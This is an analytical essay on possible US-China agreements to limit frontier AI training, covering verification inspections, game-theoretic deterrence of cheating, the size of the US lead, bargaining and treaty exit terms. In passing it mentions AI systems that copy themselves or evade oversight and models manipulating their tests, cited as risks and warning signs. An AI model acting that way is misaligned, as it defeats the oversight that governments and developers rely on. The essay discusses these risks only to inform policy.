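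Inspections are easier to use when they don't require an accusation. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year without giving a reason, and together they did so 328 times before the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. An AI agreement could likewise give each side a yearly quota and let it choose sites on short notice. Eighteen visits a year might be enough to monitor the largest declared data centers, but finding a network of 16-chip clusters would take more than 150 times as many.

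## Would rivals hold back?

Inspections deter a government only if it would lose more by getting caught than it could gain by cheating. The possible gain depends largely on how much it values a lead in AI.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back on AI training. The table shows the value of each outcome to one country, under two beliefs about what happens when only one races.

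| What the two governments do | Value if a lone racer wins a safe lead | Value if a lone racer might cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

If a lone racer wins a safe lead, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each government would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

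If racing alone might cause a disaster, each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together, though any of them may run off after a hare. A government that expects its rival to hold back with probability *q* should do the same when:

4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so *q* > 1/2

A country will hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. If being left behind counted as −2 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 80% confident. Without that confidence both countries race, so an observer can't tell from the race alone which of the two games they are playing.

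*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes something close to a stag hunt. Neither government would benefit from losing control of an AI system that copies itself or evades oversight, but each would have every reason to abandon an agreement if it thought the other country's companies were secretly pressing ahead. If Wagman is right, verification alone could make restraint rational, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma governments would also need penalties.

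### When cheating pays

Let *g* be what a government gains from a secret training run that nobody discovers, and *L* what it loses if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating pays on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*. It does not pay when:

*p* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

If a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The loss might include sanctions, an end to chip imports and a rival that starts racing again. Any one of the methods that catch half of all violations would deter such a government, so an agreement could work even with quite poor inspections.

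A decisive lead in AI would be a much larger gain. If it is worth 1,000 and the loss is still 30, deterrence requires a more than 97% chance of detection. To bring that figure back to 25%, the loss would have to be 3,000, and it is hard to think of a penalty that size short of war. A government with a decisive lead might also be too powerful to punish, in which case even near-certain detection would not deter it.

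American officials sometimes talk as if the gain were this large. According to the 2026 magazine article *MAD problem*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Anyone who believes this should expect China to cheat and to assume that the United States will cheat too.

But the prize is worth less if the winner might lose control of it. Suppose that a decisive lead is worth 1,000, that a loss of control would cost the cheater 10,000, and that the chance of losing control is *c*:

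*g* = 1,000(1 − *c*) − 10,000*c*

If *c* is 5%, the gain is 450, and the chance of detection must still be about 94% to deter cheating. If *c* is 10%, the gain is −100, and the government would not cheat even with no chance of detection. The values are invented, but a small change in what a government believes about the danger can matter more than a large improvement in inspections. Convincing evidence of the danger would therefore help an agreement at least as much as better sensors.

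Frequent checks make cheating more likely to be detected and also limit the gain from it, since a cheat who is caught after a month has gained at most a month of progress.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is roughly how far China could advance undetected before the United States fell behind. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes about seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it might grow to nine. A secret 90-day run would be much shorter than any of these leads, so the United States would have some time to notice and respond.

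Test scores are more confusing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Then the testing firm Artificial Analysis added harder tests to its index, including real software engineering and scientific research. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the new version and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 28% lower. The Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one.

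So Chinese developers did not fall that far behind in a few weeks. Most of the change probably came from the switch to new tests. But 祁 thinks the new tests are closer to what matters, because they measure whether a model can work alone for a long time on difficult problems. 祁 also suspects that using AI to improve AI has begun to help the leading companies pull away. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, and in November Anthropic's internal model was already well ahead of its public one.

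Who leads, and by how much, also depends on what is measured. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* puts the United States ahead in models and software and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei's reported output of 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year is less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

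The gap affects which kind of limit each government would accept. If both countries slowed at the same rate, China would stay six or seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A cap at a fixed number of FLOP would let Chinese developers increase their training compute until they reached it, and the American lead would shrink to whatever advantage came from better algorithms. The United States therefore has reason to prefer equal slowing, and China has reason to prefer a common cap that its developers have not yet reached.

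### Bargaining with the country in second place

In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whom *MAD problem* cites, says that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, and that China's nineteenth-century "unequal treaties" have also made officials wary of any deal that might slow the country down or keep it in second place. Moscow was similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan.

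The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to pacing if the deal leaves it permanently behind, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would ease the pressure if Beijing agreed to slow down.

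In the earlier table, throttling lowers the value China gets when both countries race. If a shortage of chips meant China expected 1 from a race instead of 2, joint restraint, which it values at 4, would look better by comparison. But the threat works only if the United States also makes a believable promise to stop throttling. A government that expects to be throttled anyway gains nothing by agreeing to pace. China could reasonably expect this, since American chip controls have been in place since 2022 and nobody in Washington has publicly said what China could do to have them lifted.

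Amodei and the throttling proposal differ on this point, although both combine pressure with talks. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If the controls stay whatever China does, they may preserve the American lead, but the United States can't also offer to lift them in return for restraint. It would need to offer something else, such as access to finished models or a guarantee against tighter controls.

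China can also apply pressure. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists access to Chinese critical minerals and magnets among the things the Trump administration was trying to secure, and warns that repeated 90-day pauses in tariffs were damaging its credibility. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries rapidly escalated trade and technology restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to remove them. By the end of that year, Washington was holding back new export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. The chip rule of November 2026 suggests it has since become bolder. Even so, a threat to throttle China would be more credible if the United States had a second source of magnets.

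Some American analysts doubt that any bargain would hold. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, argues that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. In the institute's view, American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments as low, though it favors talks.

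The point about courts matters because a secret American violation would probably come out sooner than a Chinese one. In the formula for cheating, *p* would be higher for the United States, so the same penalties would deter it but not China. This is a good reason to insist on inspections in China, but it doesn't show what China intends. If a country that is behind wants limits on the leader, as the institute says, there may be terms China would accept without anyone having to slow it down first.

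### A pact without trust

Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on what each would slow down or pause when they appeared, rather than bargain over who finishes first. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly skillful attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and an unusual jump in chip use. The governments would act before a model became dangerous, and only if progress was outpacing the protective measures.

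A temporary brake is easier to accept than a permanent limit, because each country gives up some months but keeps its place in the race. It also makes cheating less tempting, at least when a few months of secret work would not decide the outcome. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the sensible choice, which is the condition *p* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*).

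Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Its members include the United States and China. Its standards are not legally binding, but experts from other countries review how well each member applies them, and the task force publishes lists of countries with serious gaps. Foreign banks then check transactions with those countries more closely, and the countries lose business as a result. Most of the listed countries have been small or medium-sized. A bank can treat all customers in a small economy with suspicion, but it could hardly do the same for China or the United States.

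The warning signs would also need numerical thresholds. A company's chip use might jump because it has started a dangerous training run or because it has gained 100 million customers, and its government would prefer the second explanation. Two governments could agree on a threshold beforehand, such as a doubling of research computing within three months, and let outside evaluators measure it, though they would still have to agree on who the evaluators were.

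### Companies, investors and smaller states

A government that wants to hold back must also restrain its own companies, which compete with one another. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favored slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may spread practices that help with hiring, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up a training run that its competitors are going ahead with.

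China may have more companies to restrain. The United States has three frontier developers, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns near the top, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. If each company independently had a 95% chance of obeying a limit, the chance that all of them would obey is:

0.95^3 ≈ 86% for three companies

0.95^30 ≈ 21% for thirty

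The comparison overstates China's problem in one respect, because few of those companies have the chips for the largest training runs. If an agreement covered only those runs, Beijing would need to watch only a handful of companies.

Investors add to the pressure on both the companies and Washington. American technology companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds by late September 2026, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026). Bondholders are owed interest even if a treaty leaves a data center idle, so a company deep in debt would find a pause much harder to survive than one that had built out of its profits. There is also pressure to slow down. Lenders have begun to charge more, and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American data-center projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter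 of 2026. That opposition, which is mainly about things like electricity bills, might slow the growth of training runs without any agreement, but only in the United States, which would make Washington more anxious about China.

García Herrero concludes from the September summit that neither country intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, has no part in the conversation. Yet American pressure on China depends on some of those countries. The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan to TSMC, and South Korea to two of the three companies that make high-speed memory for AI chips. If their governments thought Washington was bargaining away their exports without asking them, they might stop cooperating. Other states could weaken an agreement by hosting companies that wanted to escape it.

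### Helping a rival stay safe

Rivals have often cooperated on dangerous technology while continuing to compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes several motives. Rival governments may face a risk that neither can manage alone, want to avoid a misunderstanding, or need to share a very large cost, as with the International Space Station. The country that leads in a technology may also be safer if its rival has fewer accidents.

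The last of these explains why, in the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks for nuclear weapons (permissive action links). An unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The earlier point that complex technology takes more trust to share comes from Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study, which Hatz reviews. It compares American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed.

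In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists began working together to protect nuclear material from theft, and the United States paid for fences, alarms and better records. The work lasted two decades, until Russia ended most of it after annexing Crimea. Similar cooperation with China began in 1994 and led to a joint demonstration of security equipment in Beijing in 1998. It collapsed the next year, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied.

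The two countries tried again and opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed the official cooperation. Experts from both countries met at the center in July 2026 to continue discussions. The record shows that rivals can help each other while they compete, but that one political crisis can undo years of work, even on a subject as uncontroversial as stopping nuclear theft.

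AI safety research is harder to separate from the rest of the technology. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but methods that make a model safer can also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is one example. A leading country that shared such a method might help its rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues add that testing a model for weapons knowledge could expose military secrets, and that a partner might hide a weakness in equipment the two countries build together. They find verification methods and shared protocols most suitable for joint work.

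RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on incident reports and procedures for managing risk. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 fits this advice. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for more from the same round of talks, including a way to define urgent safety concerns and some shared research. RAND's approach reveals less to the other side, but verification equipment that both sides trust will probably require their engineers to work together at some point.

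### How arms-control treaties end

Agreements that begin well may not last. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001, when the inspections ended as planned but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of the formerly banned type sixteen days later.

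American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built hundreds of such missiles. The United States had also cited outside threats when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defenses against terrorists and "rogue states". Russia responded the next day by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads. An AI agreement between two countries could face the same problem if a third began to catch up.

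New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

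That kind of restraint is possible because extra warheads add so little that neither country would gain much by cheating. It is also fragile, because the two countries can no longer inspect each other's bases. An informal promise like this would be much harder to keep if governments believe that one more training run could give them a decisive lead.

### When to lift the limits

Governments might be more willing to accept a limit if they knew when it would end. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defined what would count as solving the problem. Most set out how a country could leave. An AI agreement needs more than exit terms, because the countries that sign it will want the benefits of better models once they can build them safely.

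A good condition for lifting a limit would track the real danger, and both sides would be able to tell when it had been met. These requirements tend to conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Japan did something like this with the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave, it started designing the largest battleships ever built.

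A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to confirm, but it would not show that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an accident on purpose. Tests of protective measures assess the danger more directly. Finke cites one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a government that had lifted the limit after the first result would have done so too early.

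Finke therefore recommends starting with the limit and working out the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. This would at least give governments a deadline. But if efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve as much after five years as a run 243 times larger would have at the start.

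Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took around four months. A country that already had enough chips could wait out the notice period, train for 90 days and have a new model seven months after giving notice. That equals the American lead in Finke's scenario, so the United States would have to start preparing to resume training as soon as it received notice.

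Scher and colleagues worry that one departure would set off others, so their draft makes leaving much harder. During its twelve months' notice, a departing country must help the other members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. They also suggest placing important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. These terms would make an agreement more durable than Finke's, but governments would be more willing to sign one that is easier to leave. The first agreement between the United States and China is much more likely to resemble Finke's, because the stricter terms would let another state seize or destroy each country's most valuable computers.
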